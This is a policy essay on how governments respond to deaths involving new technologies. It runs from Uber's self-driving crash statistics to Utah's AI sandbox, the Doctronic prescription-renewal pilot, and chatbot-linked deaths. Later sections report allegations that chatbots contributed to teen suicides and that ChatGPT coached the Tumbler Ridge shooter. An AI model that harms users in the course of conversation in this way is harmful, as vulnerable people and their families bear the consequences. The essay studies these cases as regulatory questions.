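Uber's cars drove more than a million autonomous miles in the year after the company began offering rides in Pittsburgh, according to Transport Topics' *Uber's Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles*. NVIDIA's *Uber's AI Self-Driving Cars and Trucks Have Already Driven 2M+ Autonomous Miles* (2018) reported that the total had passed two million by 7 January 2018 and that the latest million had taken 100 days. At that pace, the fleet would have reached about 2.7 million miles by the crash. Streetsblog USA's *Car Companies Failed at Regulating Themselves* (2018) puts the figure at about 3 million, which is close enough for a rough calculation.

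The same article gives the rate for human drivers in the United States as one death every 86 million miles, or about 1.2 per 100 million. If Uber's cars were exactly as safe as that, the expected number of deaths in 3 million miles would be:

3,000,000 × 1.2 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.036

For rare, independent events, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of no deaths as e^−0.036, or 96.5%, so the chance of at least one was about 3.5%. The table shows the same calculation for higher death rates.

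| True deaths per 100 million miles | Expected deaths in 3 million miles | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (human drivers) | 0.036 | 3.5% |
| 12 | 0.36 | 30% |
| 33 | 1 | 63% |
| 120 | 3.6 | 97% |

A death this early would have been unlikely if the cars were as safe as human drivers, so it was reasonable to treat it as a warning. Robohub made the same point shortly after the crash, calling the death "uncomfortably soon" while conceding that it might not reveal much statistically.

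The single death gives almost no information about how dangerous the cars were. One death in 3 million miles is a rate of 33 per 100 million miles, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 186. If the true rate were 0.8, the chance of seeing any deaths over that distance would be only 2.5%, as would the chance of seeing one or none if it were 186. The cars might have been slightly safer than human drivers or more than a hundred times as dangerous.

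The 95% interval includes the human rate because it leaves 2.5% at each end, and the chance of an early death at that rate was 3.5%, just above the cut-off. Someone who had decided beforehand to test only whether Uber was worse than human drivers, at the usual 5% level, would have concluded that it was. That conclusion is fragile because it depends on the choice of test.

The calculation also depends on whose miles are counted. Uber drew scrutiny because it had the crash, but any of the companies testing could by chance have had the first one. Daniel Malarkey of the Sightline Institute, quoted by Streetsblog USA, used the whole industry's 15 million miles, which raises the chance of at least one death at the human-driver rate to 16%.

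Malarkey concluded that there was a 16% chance that the fleet was as safe as human drivers. But 16% is the chance of a death if the cars are as safe as human drivers, not the chance that they are that safe given a death. Calculating the second figure also requires an estimate of how likely the cars were to be that safe before taking the crash into account.

Suppose an official thought that Uber's cars were equally likely to be as safe as human drivers or ten times as deadly. After one death in 3 million miles, the probability that they were as safe as human drivers falls from 50% to 12%. For an official who started at 90%, it falls to 55%. The same death therefore leaves the first official fairly sure that the cars are dangerous and the second undecided.

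Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that existing self-driving fleets could take tens or even hundreds of years to prove their safety through test driving alone. Assuming human drivers have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it takes 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the cars are as safe. If there has been one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, which would have taken Uber nearly 120 years at its pace of a million miles every 100 days.

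Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) show in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that evidence from outside the road tests can change these numbers considerably. They start with how confident an assessor already is that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, then make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief. An assessor who is 90% confident needs 69 million miles without a death to accept that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. A simple backup system that engineers can verify separately from the main software might be one good reason for that initial confidence.

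Zhao and colleagues also consider a company that blames a death on bad luck and asks to keep testing. If its earlier record was better, it has a stronger safety claim to restore. With a very long record and the same hundredfold goal, it would need roughly 9 billion more miles without a death. If the company instead redesigns the car, the old mileage may no longer be evidence of how safe the new one is.

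By December 2018 Uber had redesigned its software, removing the one-second pause and changing how the system predicted people's movements. Even if anyone had known the old version's death rate, it would have been a poor guide to the new version's.

### Why causes matter more than the count

An investigation into causes can help a regulator within months. Uber's safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing mid-block, so the software had failed in a common situation. A death from a rare combination of faults would have counted the same in the statistics but been much less worrying.

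Statistics for the location would not have helped either, because records for that stretch of road listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries in the previous ten years.

Once officials know the cause, they can also ask other companies specific questions, such as whether a car brakes when it can no longer avoid a crash but can make it less severe, or how supervisors check that a safety driver is watching the road. Companies can answer these questions before they do any more driving.

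Some warnings were available before the crash. The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) reports that a man named Miller tried to alert Uber to problems with the programme days beforehand. In Arizona, Uber was also struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between interventions by its safety drivers, while Waymo's cars averaged about 5,600 miles. California was the only state that required companies to publish how often people had to take over, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, so Arizona's officials had no such reports of their own to compare.

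Intervention figures are an unreliable measure of safety, as Zhao and colleagues warn, but the gap between Uber's and Waymo's was large enough to justify asking Uber about it.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Fourteen incidents are too few to isolate one cause, and the near misses among them probably overrepresent those that drew an official response.

The medical and American transport cases also differed in several ways at once. The medical cases involved established regulators, existing duties to report harm and, in most of them, seriously ill patients. The transport cases mostly involved governments that wanted to promote a new industry. Rules ended up stricter in medicine, but the table cannot show which difference was responsible.

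The best comparisons come from governments that reacted to the same event. Arizona and Pennsylvania were responding to the same death, involving the same company and software, so these can't explain why only Pennsylvania tightened its process. Regulators' different decisions on the French leukaemias are useful for the same reason. Even these comparisons are imperfect. For example, the death happened in Arizona, whose governor had personally welcomed Uber, and either fact might have made officials there more defensive.

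Three years is a convenient but arbitrary point for comparison. DeLeo and colleagues note that policy changes often take a decade or more to become clear. In the gene therapy case, the new NIH review was firmly in place after three years but no longer existed after twenty.

Rules that follow an incident may also have other causes. California, for instance, began requiring safety cases two and a half years after the Cruise crash. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) are cautious about this too, describing their own examples in *Recalibrating risk* as "arguably crisis-driven".

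### Overreaction or overdue correction

People who fear overreaction point to the deaths that attract no attention. Techdirt's *Pedestrian Deaths By Car In Phoenix Area Last Week* counts the Tempe crash as one of eleven pedestrian deaths around Phoenix that week and complains that critics exaggerate the importance of self-driving accidents. Those who fear overreaction also argue, as Norman did in defending Arizona's rules, that delay leads to more deaths. Oxholm (2013), in *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster*, summarises a related case for careful deliberation before vast regulatory changes.

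The figure of eleven deaths doesn't show whether Uber's cars or human drivers were safer, because people around Phoenix drive far more miles in a week than Uber's cars had driven in total. The argument about future lives is stronger, but it holds only if the technology becomes safer than human drivers and the halt delays it significantly.

Others see a strong response as overdue. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, observes that reviews after a crisis often find that policy had not allowed for extreme events. New Orleans, for example, had levees designed for "standard" hurricanes when Katrina struck. In several of the cases here, officials had missed or waived an ordinary check before the incident, and restoring it is hardly an overreaction. The CAA never inspected the Airspeeder, and the FAA waived its requirement to analyse human error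 on SpaceShipTwo.

*AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a critic who compares road tests with drug trials. A drug company cannot excuse a death in a cancer trial by arguing that people would die of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both the critic's argument and the statistical case for self-driving cars compelling.

Britain's committee weighed the possible benefits against the risk when it let the X-SCID trial resume. It was right to do so, because the children who faced the risk were also the ones who stood to benefit. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's test and had nothing to gain from it that night. The possible benefit to future road users is a weaker justification for exposing her to the risk.

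Critics can most convincingly call a halt an overreaction when it outlasts the uncertainty that prompted it. That happened less often in these cases than one might expect. NIH's broad request to stop enrolling patients lasted four weeks, and the FDA reversed part of its request on Elevidys after ten days. A short, broad pause does relatively little harm while officials find out which other operators share the fault, as long as nobody needs the product urgently.

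On lasting rules, Coglianese argues that governments improve only if people clearly assess what failed and why. By that standard, Arizona's response was too weak because its 2021 law addressed few of the causes investigators found.

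## Who can stop a test in an AI sandbox

Arizona stopped Uber's tests with a governor's letter, and California suspended Cruise under permit rules that applied to every company. A company in an AI sandbox has its own contract with the government, so the power to stop its test depends partly on terms it helped to negotiate. One example is Utah's published agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The state's medical board has already tried to have that pilot suspended.

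### What a sandbox waives

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that waives or adjusts named state rules for one company. According to its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office may exempt a company from a rule, cap the penalties for breaking it, or allow time to correct a violation before any penalty applies. Any business can apply if it uses AI, has or wants customers in Utah, and would benefit from the relief.

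The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can't grant relief unless the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 13. Commerce and Trade § 13-72-302. Regulatory mitigation agreements* (2025) requires the company to obey every law that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify. The state can't waive federal law, so the FDA keeps whatever authority it has over medical software.

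Supporters see the contract as a way to settle responsibility before anything goes wrong. Most pharmacy laws are written as if a physician approves every renewal, so a pharmacist who relied on an AI's approval could be breaking the law. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that this uncertainty discourages clinicians from using new tools even when the tools appear safe, and that an agreement removes the uncertainty.

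The companies in Utah's sandbox sell products to the public. Before Doctronic, the office had signed agreements with ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and with Dentacor, for help in diagnosing dental conditions, according to the National Law Review. These agreements cover how a company uses AI with customers in Utah, not how a developer trains a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models. If a fault in such a model harmed a patient, Utah could withdraw the waiver from the company whose product used the model, but the agreement would give the state no power over the model's developer or over other products with the same fault.

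### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic and the two state agencies signed their agreement in October 2025, and the state announced it in January 2026. The text is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which was still labeled "draft" in its heading after all parties had signed.

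The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against the AI for renewing prescriptions, and relaxed some rules on remote care. It also agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI had approved. The waiver does not cover anything else Doctronic sells.

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software checks the name and dose, then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an electronic record of prescriptions. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the answers fit its guidelines, the software approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled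 substance.

Physicians' review of the AI's decisions becomes lighter in three phases.

| Phase | Which renewals | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5 to 10% |

These numbers are too small to detect rare errors reliably. If the AI approves a dangerous renewal once in every 1,000 requests on average, the chance of no such error in 250 requests is 0.999²⁵⁰, or 78%. Over the 1,250 requests in the first two phases, assuming one per patient, the chance is still 29%. The company could therefore reach the sampling phase with a clean record even if the AI's error rate would cause regular harm across a large population.

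In the first phase, a physician should catch a dangerous renewal before the patient receives it. If no patients are injured in that phase, it mainly shows that the AI and the physicians work safely together, so how often they disagree is more useful evidence. In the third phase, at least nine in ten renewals would receive no routine physician review, though a pharmacist, who can see that a renewal came from an AI, might still question it.

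The office later made the first phase more demanding. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 renewals in that group and only with the office's approval. This is an improvement because a system that handles blood pressure tablets well may still judge anticoagulants poorly.

### Who has to report harm, and to whom

Doctronic sends the office a monthly report on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. The company must also report any adverse health outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware".

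Neither the main agreement nor its schedules set a deadline for Doctronic to report a death, and no event stops the pilot automatically. The schedules describe alerts that send an urgent case to a physician at once, but those concern only that patient's care. By comparison, a US drug sponsor has seven days to report an unexpected fatal reaction.

The company may also never hear of a serious injury. A patient who bleeds internally on an anticoagulant will probably go to an emergency department, where staff have no particular reason to contact a refill service. Patients can complain directly to the state, and Doctronic must tell them how before it handles a request. But the patient or a family member would first have to suspect that the renewal caused the injury.

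The agreement leaves an injured person free to sue Doctronic. But Doctronic must hold both agencies harmless from claims arising out of its work under the waiver, and the statute exempts the state from responsibility for damages. This is fair to taxpayers, but it means that the officials who decide whether to continue the pilot would face political blame for a mistake without having to find the money to pay for it.

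### Who can stop it

| Who | What they can stop |
|---|---|
| Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | The whole pilot, at any time and for any reason |
| Doctronic | The whole pilot, on the same terms |
| Division of Professional Licensing | Not named in the termination clause, but can enforce its rules again if Doctronic breaks the agreement |
| Medical Licensing Board | Nothing; it advises the division |
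| Reviewing physician | One renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, in Phase 1 |
| Pharmacist | Can refer one renewal to a Doctronic physician |
| Patient | Can ask for a physician or complain to the state |

Utah's office can end a test without a reason, and the company has no property right in staying in the sandbox. This power is broader than the California DMV's power over driving permits, because the DMV must find grounds such as an unreasonable risk and the company can ask for a hearing. Once the Utah office gives notice, the ordinary licensing rules apply again and the AI can no longer lawfully approve renewals.

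Ending the agreement is a drastic step, and the contract has no formal procedure for pausing and restarting the pilot. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can ask for more detailed reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the plan is inadequate. The office can also require extra safeguards, which could probably include bringing back physician review of every renewal. That would be a sensible first response to a death, because patients could keep getting their medicine while officials investigated.

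An official still has to decide to stop the test, and that official's office also approved Doctronic's proposal, negotiated the agreement and wants the data. This is a reason to settle some of the decision beforehand, though it does not make the office's judgment dishonest.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension pending further discussion. *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* (Cabrera, 2026) quotes the letter at length. No one had reported a serious injury, so the board was objecting to the pilot's design and to how the state had approved it.

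The board argued that a renewal gives a physician a chance to reassess the patient, since the dose may need adjusting or a new medicine may interact with the old one. It wrote that patients who keep refilling without an assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". The board also complained that the state had consulted it only after the system went live, and wrote that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to protect patients.

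The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent by the heads of both agencies, relied mainly on the pilot still being in its first phase. A licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care". The AI also had to ask about side effects, interactions and whether the medicine was still working, much as a physician would.

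The agencies replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the proposal before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. The agencies also denied any financial interest in the outcome, reminded the board that its role was advisory, and objected that its members had written the letter outside a public meeting.

The state had the better argument on immediate suspension. A physician was approving each renewal, so stopping the pilot would have removed little risk that week unless the physicians were approving whatever the AI recommended. That was possible, since they worked for Doctronic and people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right, as Uber's safety driver did. But the board had no evidence of it.

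The refusal was a much weaker answer to the board's longer-term concern about what would happen when the AI began to renew prescriptions without prior approval. The presence of physicians in Phase 1 doesn't address that concern.

Other physicians had similar doubts. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board in a June letter to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes a wider medical debate about handing AI tasks that only doctors could perform until now.

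### What the state changed afterwards

Two weeks after refusing to suspend the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded several points in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May. It considered whether Doctronic should need a patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has collected, but it does not reliably show recent blood tests, a new diagnosis, or a note that a doctor meant to stop the medicine.

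The office pointed out in its memo that ordinary care often works with the same gaps. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many medicines without the prescriber's approval, and clinics commonly approve renewals in batches with little individual review. But the office acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. It also accepted that records matter most in treating chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's pilot covers.

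The office considered three options:

- Doctronic could renew only if it obtained the patient's record from another provider or the patient accepted a free video appointment.
- Doctronic would recommend one of those steps, and record the reason if the patient declined.
- Nothing would change.

It chose the middle option. It reasoned that a strict requirement would add little safety, that many ordinary renewals rest on no better information, and that the pilot would produce useful data. It also noted that a strict requirement could shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate in the memo. The memo cited another estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Like the arguments for self-driving cars and drones, this counts the harm of delay. It is a good reason to try to make renewals easier,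 but it doesn't show how many of those deaths this service could prevent. Some patients stop taking a medicine because of its cost or side effects, and a faster renewal would not help them much.

The memo's reasoning is not entirely consistent. It justified the softer rule partly by claiming that the list of permitted drugs already excluded those for which a full record would matter most. But it later proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and requiring current laboratory results before Doctronic could renew three drugs that prevent blood clots. It also called for a blood test on file for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The board had therefore been right to worry about renewing at least some of the approved medicines without a proper assessment.

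The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service undermined the legal remedies in the agreement. The terms included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A court might have refused to enforce these terms, but an injured patient could have read them and given up on a claim. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

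The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* includes slides that officials prepared for the medical board. They list outside checks of the company's data and changes to the terms among the improvements to the pilot. The FAQ confirms that flecainide and butalbital, a headache medicine, were removed from the pilot's drug list. The office has also set up a working group with the board and now shows it new proposals before approving them. The board failed to get the pilot suspended, but it gained much of the influence it said it should have had from the start.

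### What the first results show

About three months after launch, Doctronic had filed two monthly reports, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses. The office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

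Fuller results followed in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In most of the rest, the physician wanted more information but a second physician thought the renewal was fine, so at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations. Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew.

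These figures are encouraging, but the sample was small and the company's own physicians supplied the judgments. The 97% figure also rests on a lenient standard, because a renewal passes if either physician approves it. Physicians disagree with each other too, so a fair test would compare how often they disagree with the AI to how often they disagree among themselves. State officials told the medical board that the two rates were about the same, and the officials have started an independent evaluation.

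Excess caution is a safe error in a pilot, but the system may not stay that cautious. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. Agreement rates measured before such a change would be weaker evidence about the system afterward, just as Uber's mileage with its old software was little evidence about the new version.

Doctronic's agreement lists how often the system and physicians concur as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate. In Utah's second refill pilot, the mental health company Legion Health must agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's early results would fall short of the first threshold if officials applied it in the same way, but Legion's pilot is narrower and covers only psychiatric medicines.

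The Doctronic pilot was still in Phase 1 about seven months into the partnership, and its twelve-month term ran out in October 2026. When the parties signed, the statute allowed one twelve-month extension, according to FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 13. Commerce and Trade § 13-72-305. Program extension* (2025). The office now says it may grant two. According to a late-October version of its FAQ, it is up to the office whether to continue the pilot, and the FAQ lists no decision.

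The wider programme has kept growing. Officials told the medical board they had about 40 new proposals to evaluate. In October the state added three more pilots, including one in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

### An automatic pause in the newer pilots

Utah's newest agreements include an automatic stop, which Doctronic's agreement lacks. The stop applies to what the office calls care pathway pilots, in which an AI assesses a patient and recommends treatment for a narrow set of conditions. In these pilots, Nolla Health treats mild acne with creams and gels, and Expect Fitness provides physical therapy exercises.

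These companies must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses the AI's independent work, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. No official has to decide that the event was serious enough or risk blame for acting too soon. The US spaceflight law, by contrast, only allowed regulators to write a rule after an accident, and they never did.

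The pause also limits the disruption from a false alarm, because patients can still get treatment while a physician reviews each case. The company therefore has less reason to dispute whether the AI caused the harm. But the pause only works if the company learns about the event and recognises it as severe.

The other entry conditions are stricter too. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription at first, and the AI needs at least 95% agreement and no missed safety exclusions before review becomes lighter. Oddly, patients prescribed an acne cream now have stronger protection than patients refilling a blood thinner. Officials regard starting a treatment as riskier than renewing it, which is true for any given medicine. But the medicines on Doctronic's list can do far more damage than those on Nolla's, and the state could add the 24-hour rule to the refill pilots and still learn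 everything it hopes to from them.

### Texas, the European Union and a federal proposal

Other governments have chosen different terms. Arizona and Texas have created AI sandboxes, and Wyoming was preparing one when Utah launched the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Delaware has been drafting legislation for another, according to Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI*.

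Texas created its sandbox in the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, which took effect in January 2026. A company can test for up to 36 months, three times as long as Utah initially allows, and the state's Department of Information Resources can extend the test period for good cause. Participants report every quarter on performance, risks and feedback from the people affected. The state may not punish a company for breaking a waived rule, but it cannot waive the Act's own bans, such as the one on AI designed to encourage people to harm themselves.

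Another Texas agency can recommend removing a company from the sandbox if its system poses an undue risk to public safety or breaks a law that still applies. Utah's medical board had no such formal role. If it had, officials would at least have had to deal with its request as part of the programme. But a recommendation isn't binding, and a quarterly report could arrive almost three months after a death.

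Article 57 of the EU's AI Act lets companies use a sandbox to develop and train an AI system as well as test it, under a plan agreed with a national authority. If a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights emerges, the company must reduce it. If it can't be reduced effectively, the authority can suspend the test, temporarily or permanently. This ground is narrower than Utah's "any reason", but European authorities also keep their ordinary supervisory powers.

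The EU AI Act leaves companies in a sandbox liable for damage to third parties. But a company that follows its sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, which gives it some reason to disclose problems early. As adopted in 2024, the Act required each member state to have a sandbox running by August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would also let the EU's AI Office run one, for AI systems built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model. That sandbox would involve frontier AI developers more directly than anything in Utah does.

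US Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let companies ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from federal rules, in two-year terms totaling up to ten years. Companies would have to report consumer harm within 72 hours, a firmer duty than Doctronic's.

Cruz argues that outdated rules hold back useful products and American competitiveness. The consumer group Public Citizen objects that the bill would treat Americans as test subjects. The more specific problem is the length of the waivers, because a temporary exemption is easy to defend as an experiment, but after ten years officials would find it much harder to withdraw one that a company and its customers depend on.

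### Reporting duties for frontier developers

State laws on frontier AI apply to the companies that train the largest models, whether or not those companies are in a sandbox. Unlike sandbox programs, these laws do not waive any rules.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours, with duties beginning in January 2027.

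Both laws are aimed at catastrophes. California's definition covers injuries or deaths that result from the theft of a model or from a developer losing control of it. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A single death caused by a wrong answer from a chatbot or a refill service would probably not count, so the first death from a product built on a frontier model might not have to be reported under either law.

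Neither California's law nor New York's gives an agency a procedure for ordering a model out of use. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the changes Governor Hochul negotiated removed that ban.

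## What the record predicts for sandboxes that host frontier AI

Nobody appears to have died yet because of a product in an AI sandbox. But families have blamed publicly available chatbots for several deaths since 2023, and governments' reactions give some idea of how a sandbox's host would respond to a death.

### Suicides linked to chatbots

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after long exchanges with Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters. Her family sued in September 2025. The mother of another teenager, Sewell Setzer, also sued, alleging that the company lacked adequate safeguards even though he had repeatedly expressed suicidal thoughts. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle both cases on sealed terms, according to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides*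 (2026). The cases therefore ended without a court ruling on whether the chatbots had contributed to either teenager's death.

California legislators acted before any such ruling. Since 1 January 2026, the state has required companies to tell users of companion chatbots that they are talking to a machine, and to have a protocol for mental health crises. Companies must also give minors extra protection, such as regular breaks, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

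In September the state named a second law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. It limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot and requires companies to alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A company that fails to act could be liable (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

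OpenAI supported the second law. Industry support makes a bill easier to pass, but it can narrow what the law covers. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All twelve require a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, usually as a precondition for offering the chatbot in the state. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Colorado's will take effect more than three years after Peralta's death.

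Courts have mostly dealt with preliminary questions. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and himself. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the ruling depended on how much the case overlapped with others in state court. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

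In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe and failed to warn users of its dangers. The state's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation into a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the accused gunman allegedly consulted ChatGPT. Florida had loosened its law on driverless cars after two deaths involving Tesla's Autopilot, so its leniency towards driverless cars did not extend to chatbots.

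### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and finally herself, according to the authorities. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for violence eight months earlier. The company closed the account but did not tell the police. She opened a second one, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

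OpenAI accepts those facts, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. The plaintiffs also allege that the company's safety staff recommended telling the police and that public relations officials overruled them. OpenAI calls this false, as Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. No court has ruled on the allegation.

| Date in 2026 | Response |
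|---|---|
| 25 February | Federal ministers say they will consider changing the law unless OpenAI finds new ways to alert police |
| April | Families of seven victims sue OpenAI |
| 10 June | The federal government introduces Bill C-34, which covers social media and AI chatbots |
| 2 September | Thirty more people who were at the school sue |
| 18 September | News breaks that OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits |
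| 25 September | British Columbia's attorney general says she has asked for a change to the Criminal Code |
| 29 September | Prime Minister Mark Carney says Parliament will address AI safety in the autumn |
| Early December | Committee hearings on the bill are nearly over, with amendments due in the new year |

The threat of legislation came 15 days after the shooting (Osman, 2026), and the bill came four months after the shooting. Ministers could move quickly partly because they already had a plan to revise. Two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged them in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* to add chatbots to online harms legislation. This fits Kingdon's account, in which a disaster does most to change policy when a worked-out proposal is available.

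Enforcement will take much longer. In June, officials said the bill could take a year to pass and the new regulator another 18 months to set up, according to Cheng of Reuters. On that schedule, the regulator would start work around December 2028, nearly three years after the shooting.

The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. They would also have to report their criteria for notifying the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). Disclosing those criteria is a weaker duty than reporting threats, but Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told The Canadian Press in *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

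Later reports of what ChatGPT had said to the shooter renewed the pressure. Karadeglija wrote in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) that media accounts suggested the chatbot had coached her. When Carney said Parliament would address AI safety, Karadeglija added, it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law. As of 5 December the government still backed C-34, and MediaPolicy.ca, in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), expected the government's majority to decide which changes survive.

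None of these measures took ChatGPT off the market. Governments had never licensed it, so, like Arizona's officials in 2018, they had no license to revoke.

### Did the places that courted AI firms tighten their rules?

Arizona, Texas and Utah have created AI sandboxes, and none of them is among the twelve states with companion chatbot laws. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). A chatbot bill passed a committee in Utah in February, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

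Utah passed a narrower law in 2025, covering chatbots used for mental health. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) lists it among the first state laws written specifically for chatbots. Utah's sandbox also has a participant in mental health, so a host can promote a kind of product and regulate it at the same time. There is no clear sign that a death prompted the law.

California is the best example of a place that profits from AI companies and tightened its rules anyway. It had less to fear from competition than Arizona did with Uber, because a chatbot law applies to any company that serves Californians, wherever its offices are. A chatbot company could avoid such a law only by giving up its Californian customers, whereas Uber could avoid California's permit requirement by moving its cars to another state.

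States may still compete for AI companies' offices and pilots, but a company gains little by leaving a state if that state's rules still apply when it serves users there. This weakens one explanation for lenient responses, that states fear driving companies away.

### Four predictions for a sandbox

The earlier cases support four predictions about what would happen if officials linked a death or serious injury to a product in a state AI sandbox.

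| Prediction | Where it applies | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses the product before the government orders it to | Pilots without an automatic stop | The company keeps the product running until officials intervene |
| The host stops that company and keeps the programme | Other pilots do not use the same faulty model | The host halts all similar pilots for more than 30 days |
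| Lasting new conditions come from a higher government, a court or an outside investigator | Hosts whose own office approved the pilot | Within three years the host tightens the rules for every participant without pressure from any of them |
| The host is likelier to close the programme if the company withheld information or few local interests depend on it | Comparisons across several hosts | Hosts close large programmes with candid companies just as often |

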